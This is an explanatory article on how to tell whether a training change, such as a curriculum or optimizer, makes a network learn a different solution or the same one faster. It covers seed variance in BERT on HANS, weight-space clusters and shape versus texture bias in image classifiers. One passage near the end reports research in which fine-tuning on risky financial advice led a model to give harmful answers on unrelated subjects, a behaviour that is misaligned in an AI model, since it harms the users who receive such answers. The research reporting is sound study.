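# How to tell whether two trained networks learned different solutions or the same one at different speeds

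## Same solution sooner, or a different solution

To train a neural network, software runs a batch of examples through it, computes the loss (a number for how far the outputs are from the right answers) and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on that batch a little. Each such update is called a step, and training takes many of them. Changing part of this process, such as the update rule, the size of the network or the order of the examples, may lead to the same solution sooner or to a different one. A solution here means the network's input-output behaviour together with its mechanism, the internal computation that turns inputs into outputs.

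Suppose two copies of a network train on the same texts, one in shuffled order and the other in order from easy to hard, called a curriculum. At step 10,000, the curriculum copy answers more test questions correctly. It may only be further along, in which case the shuffled copy will have the same abilities and make the same mistakes at around step 12,000, and the curriculum only saves computing time. Or the curriculum copy may have learned something the shuffled copy never learns. For example, it may have learned a rule of grammar where the shuffled copy relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. In that case, the two networks may behave differently on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

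Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained language models with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) for a little over 9,000 steps, with the texts either shuffled or strictly sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. Five of the six orderings beat the shuffled baseline up to about 4 billion tokens, and then their lead shrank. Sorting by text length matched the baseline's performance with 27.5% fewer steps, while sorting by variety of vocabulary reached a peak 1.8% above the baseline's with 17.9% fewer steps. The shrinking lead suggests a difference in speed, and the higher peak hints at something more. The experiment cannot show whether the models learned different solutions, because the researchers measured only average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

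Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the second explanation deserves to be taken seriously. They say researchers have borrowed their intuitions from convex problems, where update rules differ only in how fast they reach the minimum. The loss of a neural network has many minima, and different rules can reach different ones. In a small demonstration, they trained networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, from identical starting weights. Because the rules learn at different speeds, they tuned each one separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task. Networks trained with Shampoo, a rule that takes account of how weights interact, retained more of what they had learned on the earlier tasks than networks trained with two more common rules. Their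 representations (the activations of a layer over a fixed set of inputs) also occupied fewer dimensions. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) similarly argues that two update rules applied to financial time series can give statistically indistinguishable test losses and still produce different functions.

### One clock for every measurement

Let m(t) be a list of measurements on the baseline run at step t, taken from a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The list might hold test accuracy, accuracy on some unusual kind of sentence, and a few numbers that describe the representations. Let c(t) be the same list for the changed run. The change has a pure speed effect if one increasing function φ gives

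c(t) ≈ m(φ(t))

for every measurement on the list at once. The sign ≈ means "to within the spread between seeds", a seed being the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the shuffling. The function φ translates between two clocks: φ(10,000) = 12,000 means that the changed run at step 10,000 stands where the baseline stands at step 12,000. The change has a mechanism effect if no such φ exists, so that the changed run arrives at a solution that the baseline does not pass through.

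A fast run may surpass the baseline's last checkpoint, and then m(φ(t)) is undefined until someone trains the baseline for longer. The 1.8% higher peak that Zhang and colleagues report is an example. A longer shuffled run might reach the same level or plateau below it.

The closest published form of φ comes from image classification. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) treat a training run as a path through the space of predictions, with one point for each checkpoint. They point out that keeping only every second checkpoint gives the same path at twice the speed, yet a distance that compares the two versions step by step is greater than zero. So they replace the step count with progress, a number from 0 to 1 that locates a network's predictions between "ignorance" (equal probability for every class)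 and "truth" (the correct labels), and compare runs at equal progress.

The experiments covered 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A large residual network with 43.9 million parameters followed nearly the same path as a small one with 0.3 million but moved farther along it per step, so the two differed mainly in speed. Networks with different architectures, such as convolutional and fully connected ones, took paths that remained distinguishable when compared at equal progress. The update rule made a smaller difference. These paths describe only the networks' predictions, so the two residual networks could predict alike throughout training and still compute their predictions differently.

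They found that networks that had first learned random labels started far from the usual point but soon joined the usual path. This complicates the definition, because such a run ends in the usual place, yet a φ fits it only from the point where the paths join, not from step 0. Anyone who reports a speed effect should therefore say which part of training it covers.

### Why one measurement cannot decide

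Now let m and c be single curves, such as the test accuracy of the baseline and the changed run, and let both rise steadily and without jumps from 10% to 80%. For each step t of the changed run, there is exactly one step φ(t) at which the baseline has the same accuracy, so m(φ(t)) = c(t). This function, φ = m⁻¹ ∘ c, is increasing because both curves are. The construction doesn't depend on what the networks learned. It would work for any two curves that rise this way over the same range, including a network's accuracy and a child's height, suitably rescaled.

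A second measurement removes that freedom. In the invented example below, in-distribution accuracy is measured on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on test data that differ from the training data in a known way. Both accuracies vary by about two points between seeds.

| Run | Step | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
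| Baseline | 4,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Baseline | 8,000 | 70% | 48% |
| Baseline | 12,000 | 80% | 55% |
| Curriculum A | 10,000 | 80% | 56% |
| Curriculum B | 10,000 | 80% | 41% |

Matching in-distribution accuracy gives φ(10,000) = 12,000 for both curricula, so both are ahead of the baseline. At the matched steps, curriculum A's OOD accuracy is within a point of the baseline's, but curriculum B's differs by 14 points. The baseline passes through B's OOD accuracy of 41% shortly after step 4,000, when its in-distribution accuracy is still near 60%, so no single φ can match both accuracies for B. One measurement has to align the runs, and at least one more has to test the alignment. Loss matching follows this scheme by aligning runs at equal loss.

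A mismatch much larger than the variation between seeds rules out a pure speed effect. A match is weaker evidence because it supports a pure speed effect only for the measurements compared, and another measurement could reveal a mismatch.

Statisticians ran into the same ambiguity with growth curves, because children have similar growth spurts at different ages. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) notes that when timing and height both vary, they cannot be separately identified without extra assumptions. More runs do not help if each adds only another curve of the same kind. *Functional Registration and Local Variations* (Chakraborty and Panaretos, 2017) constructs a family of random curves that could have arisen in two incompatible ways. In the first, every curve begins as a straight line with a random slope, and a distorted clock bends it in one of two ways, chosen by a coin toss.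 In the second, the clocks are all correct and the curves have two bent shapes from the start. The resulting curves are identical, so no sample of them, however large, can show which account is true. The paper proves that timing and shape can be told apart when every underlying curve is a scaled copy of one shape and the clocks are correct on average, but this guarantee is lost if a second shape is allowed.

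A plateau is no better evidence of a different solution. One curve may climb evenly while another stays flat for half the time and then climbs. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues, 2026) shows that re-timing can make the mismatch between two such curves arbitrarily small, and that re-timing with pauses allowed can turn the even climb into the delayed one exactly. A run that stays at chance for 5,000 steps and then improves may therefore be on the ordinary path. A plateau does make alignment harder, because the loss cannot determine φ while it is flat, so φ has to be set there from another measurement that is still changing.

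The argument requires curves that rise steadily. When Zhang and colleagues sorted texts by perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts them), average accuracy rose early and then dropped noticeably. Re-timing cannot turn a baseline that only rises into a curve that falls. A single measurement could therefore, in principle, rule out a pure speed effect in this case, provided the drop is larger than the difference between seeds.

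### Same outputs, same activations, same mechanism

What a successful φ can show depends on which measures are on the list. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts the available measures into two families. Functional similarity measures compare two networks' outputs on the same inputs. Representational similarity measures compare their activations. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, the representation is a table with N rows and D columns, and the measure scores how alike two such tables are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used example.

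The tables can't be compared column by column, because neuron 7 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 7 in another. Most measures therefore ignore the order of the columns, and many also ignore rotations of the whole cloud of points. But a measure that ignores too much is useless. For example, if a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation, and the layer has more neurons than there are inputs, it treats all full-rank representations as equal.

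If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the gap. But networks with the same outputs can still have different representations, and they may also behave differently on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to reveal the differences.

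Networks with similar representations don't necessarily share a mechanism, and "same mechanism" has a definite meaning only at a chosen level of description. Two seeds practically never match in their individual weights, while all networks that get every training answer right match in their outputs on the training set. Useful claims lie somewhere between these levels. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that two systems can agree in how they process information and look quite different at a lower level of detail. For example, two programs that sort a list by merging short sorted lists share an algorithm even if they are written in different languages, while a program that sorts by swapping neighbours uses a different algorithm to produce the same result. Whether networks trained on modular addition learn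 one algorithm or two depends largely on the level chosen. The level also matters for interpreting *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which found that curricula change how long a language model spends in shared phases of training but create no new phases. That is a speed effect at the level of broad phases, and a finer description might reveal other differences.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the spread between seeds

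A fingerprint is a measurable signature, behavioural or internal, that distinguishes one learned solution from another. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) require representational measures to be sensitive, meaning that they respond to differences that matter, and specific, meaning that they ignore differences that don't. Both requirements apply to fingerprints in general. Either is trivial to meet alone, since a test that flags every pair of networks as different has perfect sensitivity and a test that flags none has perfect specificity.

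Measures can fail badly on specificity. Ding and colleagues examined a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis on two language models that differed only in their seed. By this measure, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Progress through training can also look like a difference in solution. Two checkpoints of one run, at steps 5,000 and 10,000, differ in accuracy and usually in their representations too. A fingerprint that changes with progress alone will therefore make every faster run look like a different solution.

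To check either property, a researcher needs pairs of networks whose true relation is known. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, establishes this relation either from the networks' predictions or from how researchers trained them. Predictions cannot reveal a difference in mechanism that does not affect behaviour. Different training does not guarantee a different solution unless the designers force the difference, for instance by giving one group of networks a cue that the other group never sees.

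Ding and colleagues call a difference between representations detectable only if it exceeds the difference between networks trained from different random initial weights. The same standard suits any measurement on the list m(t). Zhang and colleagues trained only one model per ordering in their strict-sorting experiment, so there is no variation between seeds to compare with the 1.8% lead or the late drop under perplexity sorting.

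Seeds also need to be compared at equal progress. Suppose every seed learns a rule abruptly, some at step 3,000 and others at step 6,000. At step 4,500 the seeds look very different, and their average climbs gradually even though each run climbs abruptly. Chabassier and colleagues describe the same distortion in medicine. Their simulated patients each lose weight sharply and then rebound, but at different times, so the average shows a long, shallow dip with no rebound. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far apart seeds are at each level of progress, and they found that the paths of different seeds are very close together.

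That closeness is not universal. Ding and colleagues built part of their benchmark on the observation that changing only the seed sometimes changes OOD accuracy a lot. If the unchanged training already leads some seeds to a rule and others to a shortcut, the spread between seeds includes a difference in mechanism, and a changed run can learn a different solution and still fall within that spread. The change may then alter how many seeds learn each solution, which takes dozens of runs to detect.

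## One hundred BERT models that agree on the test set and disagree outside it

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT-base 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The 100 networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data, but on one simple kind of sentence their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. BERT-base is a language model with 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) that Google released in 2018. It is tiny by current standards, so these results are historical. A later team studied the same 100 networks to find out whether the ones that did badly had learned a different rule or only needed more training.

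### The word-overlap rule

The networks learned natural language inference, the task of labeling how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training data came from MNLI, a collection of 393,000 such pairs that crowd workers helped to write.

A network can get some of these pairs right without using grammar, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the MNLI training pairs with this complete overlap, and the rule labels 2,158 of them correctly and 261 incorrectly. Training on the 261 exceptions does little to discourage the rule. In 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't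 care" and "I care", so a network can keep the word-overlap rule and add a second shortcut for negation.

To find out which rule a network follows, they built a diagnostic set called HANS. A diagnostic set consists of test examples on which two candidate rules give different answers. These two pairs show the idea:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Word-overlap rule | Syntactic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
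| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Non-entailment |

Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so the word-overlap rule labels both pairs "entailment". A syntactic rule depends on who paid, which the word "by" marks, so it labels both pairs correctly and differs from the word-overlap rule only on the second.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. A third of them test the word-overlap rule. The others test two narrower shortcuts, which treat the premise as entailing any unbroken run of its words ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced") or any complete grammatical unit within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept"). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen combined contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" because the two were often hard to tell apart for these sentences. The correct label is "entailment"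 for half of the templates, so chance is 50%. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that an unfamiliar verb could not explain a failure.

Accuracy on only one half of HANS can't show whether a network relies on word overlap. All the word-overlap pairs have complete overlap, so a network that responds only to overlap treats the entailment and non-entailment halves alike, and its accuracies on them add up to about 100%. The sum is also 100% for a network that always answers "non-entailment", since it gets every non-entailment pair right and every entailment pair wrong. A sum well above 100% means that the network uses something besides overlap.

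### One hundred runs

All 100 runs started from the same copy of BERT, already trained on a large body of general text. McCoy, Min and Linzen added a small classification layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network, training it further on MNLI for three epochs (passes through the data). The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

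On 9,815 new MNLI pairs, the 100 networks' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, compared with about 72% if their errors were independent. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526.

HANS gave a different picture. The table covers the word-overlap templates for which the correct label is "non-entailment".

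| Template | Example (premise, then hypothesis) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
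| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five templates combined, the networks scored between 5% and 55%. They varied less on the two narrower shortcuts, where nearly all of them did badly (1% to 14% and 3% to 24%).

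The random choice of test sentences cannot explain this spread. With 1,000 sentences per template, an accuracy of 19% has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, while the standard deviation between seeds on subject-object swaps is 17 points. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found the same contrast among 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in seed. Their estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 points on sketches. *UNMASK* (2026) repeats the HANS measurement for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base and reports 84.6 ± 0.2% on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs.

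When we align the runs by MNLI accuracy, they still differ in HANS accuracy, just as the invented curriculum B still differed in out-of-distribution accuracy. But MNLI accuracy barely changes late in fine-tuning, so it can't reliably align the runs there. The difference in HANS accuracy could therefore still come from some runs learning faster than others, and ruling that out requires a different kind of measurement.

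### Straight lines between networks

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared the 100 networks by their weights. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the blends αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1, form a straight line from one network to the other. Let L be the loss on MNLI validation data. If both networks lie in the same valley of L, the blends do about as well as the networks themselves. If a ridge separates them, L rises in between.

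The barrier height measures that rise against the loss one would expect from the two end points:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = the largest value, over α in [0, 1], of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

This can miss a ridge. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50. Nothing rises above 0.50, the level of the end points, so the barrier height is 0, although there is a bump of 0.10 between the second point and the fourth. The convexity gap catches it by taking the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

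CG(θ₁, θ₂) = the largest value, over γ and β in [0, 1], of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of networks, using 512 MNLI examples and blends at steps of one tenth, and grouped the networks by these distances. They found one cluster of 12 networks and a larger one with the rest. On the non-entailed word-overlap pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. HANS played no part in forming the clusters, so nothing in the method forces this match. (Ding and colleagues used the same 100 networks to test representational similarity measures, including CKA.)

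Two networks can compute in the same way and still have a ridge between them. Shuffling a network's neurons and their connections leaves its outputs unchanged but moves it to a distant point in weight space, and a straight line back may well cross a ridge. Juneja and colleagues looked for such a shuffle within BERT's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words) and found that the neurons already lined up. They also found that the width of a network's valley predicted its HANS accuracy poorly, which counts against the explanation that low-scoring networks sit in narrower valleys.

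Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words and the larger one as sensitive to syntax. The evidence for these labels is mixed. The networks that did better on the pairs that test the grammatical-unit shortcut tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that a network can use that shortcut only if it recognises grammatical units. However, a rule based only on word overlap also fails on those pairs, because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The smaller cluster must therefore use some further cue, perhaps the presence of words like "if" and "unless", which a bag of words does preserve.

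### Would more training have been enough?

The networks in the smaller cluster might still be learning more slowly and join the larger one with more training. Juneja and colleagues tested this explanation on a second set of 100 BERT models, which they had fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. These networks also formed two clusters, one of which did worse on PAWS-QQP, a diagnostic set of question pairs that have the same words in a different order. The researchers computed all the convexity gaps at three stages of the three-epoch run and tracked each network's position relative to the two cluster centres.

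Some of the shortcut-reliant networks near the boundary between the clusters moved towards the better cluster as training went on. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so their membership became more fixed.

This is more direct evidence against a speed effect than any comparison of final scores. If all the shortcut-reliant networks were merely slow, further training should bring every one of them closer to the better cluster, but the central ones moved farther from it. A difference in speed is still a good explanation for the networks at the boundary.

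The test has weaknesses. It uses QQP, where the clusters barely differ in their use of the shortcut. Their average scores on PAWS-QQP are 0.436 and 0.424, whereas the gap on HANS is 20 points. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between these clusters. Every diagnostic set has this limit, because it can only separate the rules its designers had in mind. The run was also short, and its updates shrink towards the end, which leaves little room for late changes of direction. Finally, a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't mean that every path between them has one. On MNLI, the team found curved paths from a low-scoring network to a high-scoring one along which the loss stays nearly constant, although gradient descent may not follow such a path in three epochs.

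Longer training changes HANS scores. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 epochs with five seeds. MNLI accuracy levelled off at around epoch 3, while HANS accuracy kept rising until around epoch 10. Overall HANS accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in the original HANS study. If accuracy on the entailed half stayed near 98%, accuracy on the non-entailed half was roughly 27%, compared with an average of 15% for the 100 networks after three epochs.

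The gain seems to come from rare training examples. Tu and colleagues found that the loss on non-entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. When they removed the pairs with the most overlap from the training data, HANS accuracy fell to near chance for most models, but removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that further fine-tuning on 63,390 examples that a simple bag-of-words model had trouble retaining raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 70.5%. The same number of random examples hardly helped, so the choice of examples matters more than the extra training steps.

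Part of the low average on HANS after three epochs is a speed effect, because the average keeps rising with further ordinary training. This is consistent with the clusters, since an average over five seeds can rise while a minority of runs stays behind. If 12% of runs belong to the smaller cluster, five seeds have about an even chance of including none of them. Neither team continued training the 12 networks to epoch 10, which would have shown whether they join the others by then.

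### A worse network or a different rule

The smaller cluster is also slightly worse on MNLI, at 83.9% against 84.4%, a gap of 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation. The clusters might therefore just separate good networks from poor ones, with HANS being a harder test. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters are more distinct on HANS than on MNLI, but the difference is small. The best of the smaller cluster's 12 networks is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs and 1.0 below it on MNLI. Their better argument is that the networks that are worse on MNLI tend to do better on the pairs that test the grammatical-unit shortcut, whereas a difference in general quality would push both scores in the same direction.

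The objection is stronger on QQP, where ordinary accuracy separates the clusters more clearly than the diagnostic set does. The third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, gives some evidence against it. One network out of 48 stood apart from the rest, with almost the same in-distribution score as the others (0.600 against 0.601) but a higher OOD score (0.576 against 0.537). A mechanism effect should produce this pattern, but only one network showed it.

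Juneja and colleagues compared the MNLI networks only at the end of training. A more decisive check would compare the clusters at equal MNLI accuracy, using checkpoints from when the larger cluster's networks reached 83.9%. If those checkpoints already scored 25% on the word-overlap pairs, the smaller cluster could not be an earlier stage of the same path.

Even the better networks do not follow the syntactic rule. The larger cluster averages 30% on the non-entailed half, which is below chance, and the best of the 100 networks reached only 55%. A network that relied on overlap alone would have accuracies on the two halves that sum to about 100%. Every network scored at least 93% on the entailed half, so the best network's sum is at least 148%, which shows that it uses more than overlap. The smaller cluster's sum is at most about 108%. But on passives, the sum is close to 100% for all 100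 networks. They accept "The authors were supported by the tourists, so the tourists supported the authors" almost every time, and they accept the reversed conclusion almost as often. So a network that rejects two thirds of the subject-object swaps has learned something narrower than who did what to whom.

Accuracy far below chance is also easier to interpret than accuracy at chance. A network that guesses gets about half the answers right, so a score near 0% implies a consistent but wrong rule. A score of 50% could come from guessing, from a rule that works for only some verbs, or from two shortcuts that favor opposite answers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) interpret scores this way for a task that involves turning statements into questions. On their diagnostic set, 100% indicates a rule based on sentence structure, 0% indicates a rule based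 on word order, and anything in between indicates an inconsistent use of rules.

A 66-point gap in accuracy may correspond to a modest difference inside the network, because the 1,000 sentences of a HANS template are so similar that a small shift in the network's confidence can flip hundreds of answers at once. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the loss, which changes smoothly, and still found separate groups of seeds.

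### Seeds in newer and larger models

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that their networks would have varied even more if each had been pre-trained separately. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found this effect in a small artificial setting. They pre-trained 278 small language models, differing only in seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pre-training losses were within 5% of each other and the median in-distribution accuracy was 89%. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pre-training seed.

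Slow pre-training does not explain the range. Of the 27 models with the lowest pre-training loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal representation, which raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce its outputs instead left their accuracy at about 7%. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, a similar transfer of representations raised accuracy on an out-of-distribution reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%.

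Seeds that reach different outcomes in small models can differ only in timing in larger ones. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat an earlier sequence within the 143,000 steps of training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different steps. Zhao and colleagues saw a comparable change when they randomised the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Only some runs of the half-billion-parameter model learned the answer format, while all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) likewise reports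 that the predictions of larger models grow more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

Longer pre-training may have a similar effect. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis on RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer, and found higher HANS accuracy and no clear clusters.

In newer models, the fine-tuning seed still affects some behaviours but not others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model than it did with any change of data or method the researchers tried, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

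Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closest to a negative result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training and looked for a run that behaved better than another at equal or lower training loss. The largest such difference shrank as they added test questions, so they found no sign of an alternative solution. However, they tried five types of schedule, and a solution that appears in 12 of every 100 runs would be absent from five runs about half the time.

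## Image classifiers and the cues they rely on

Testing for a shortcut with HANS required guessing the shortcut first. Research on image classifiers began with a similar guess, that networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape, which led to a long dispute about how to measure reliance on a cue. ModelDiff, a later method, looks for differences between networks without such a guess.

### A cat's outline with elephant skin

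The dispute is mostly about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. ImageNet, their usual training set, contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which the network used. Silhouettes and line drawings have no texture, but they also look unlike the training photographs, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone.

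Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly, so an unfamiliar object or texture can't explain their answers on the cue-conflict images.

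If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts towards n_s, "elephant" counts towards n_t, and "truck" doesn't count. Ten people, whose instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture, had an average shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks had shape biases of 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50, a widely used CNN), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

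Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard network. The standard network also passes through 60% accuracy during training, and comparing the two finished networks doesn't show whether the standard network's shape bias was higher at that point than at the end.

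Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 with a curriculum modelled on human eyesight from birth to age 25. The images started out blurred, with little contrast or colour, and gradually became normal. One version reached a shape bias of 0.70 with 65% accuracy, while ordinary training on the same photographs gave 0.34 with 63% accuracy. In a separate comparison with three seeds, the ordinary network preferred texture throughout training, so it is unlikely that the curriculum only led to the same solution sooner.

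This curriculum changes both the images and their order. To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues also trained a network with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. Its shape bias was clearly lower for most of training, so the order accounts for part of the effect.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compares networks with nearly equal accuracy. Randomly distorting the colours of half the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. The shift in shape bias is much smaller than the one from repainted images, but a difference in accuracy can't explain it.

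A network's measured reliance on a cue can still change as training continues. When Hermann and colleagues tripled the training time for their most shape-biased recipe, the model's shape bias rose from 55.2% to 62.2%. *Shape or Texture* (2021) examined 18 checkpoints of a ResNet-50 and found that its internal encoding of texture declined over ordinary training.

### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any increase in shape-based answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. It has the same score as a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

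Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then trained only its final layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on object labels throughout, but the higher score mostly reflects weaker recognition overall. The rotation-trained network named the shape about as often as the other network (14.2% against 13.5%) and named the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%). Its ImageNet accuracy was also much lower, at 44.4% against 75.8%.

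Kim and colleagues produced a similar effect by storing the numbers inside trained ResNets with fewer bits. As the rounding got coarser, accuracy fell and shape bias rose. Rounding doesn't teach a network to use shape, so the score fails the test of specificity here. It rises when the network is damaged, just as it would if the network had learned to prefer shape.

The images also affect the score. Style transfer repaints the background along with the object, so the elephant skin covers the whole picture while the cat's outline occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) faded the background to white and found that ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model it tested showed more shape bias as the background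 texture faded.

Kim and colleagues built an alternative to the original cue-conflict images, with separate images for shape and for texture that people could recognise more reliably. They also ranked the correct category among all the categories a network can output instead of only 16. ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new set, where 0.5 means no bias.

The cue-conflict test is still useful for comparing two networks. If they see the same images and one follows the shape in 22% of the counted answers and the other in 81%, they behave differently, even if "texture bias" is a poor name for the difference. But the comparison should report the counts n_s and n_t alongside the ratio, and the two networks should be about equally accurate.

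The score also doesn't show where in a network the difference lies. Hermann and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on the activations of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape category in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture category in 80.9%, where chance is 6.25%. So a network that usually classifies by texture can still contain considerable information about shape. Two networks with very different scores could have similar representations up to that layer and differ mainly in how the final layers weigh the two cues.

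### Removing one cue at a time

Forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues shows which one it favors, but not how much it relies on either in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree.

A network can weight texture more heavily than shape without depending on texture. For example, a network might give a category 3 points for matching the texture and 2 points for matching the shape, then pick the category with the most points. On cue-conflict images the texture always wins, so the network's shape bias is 0%. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and every other category has none, so the network loses no accuracy.

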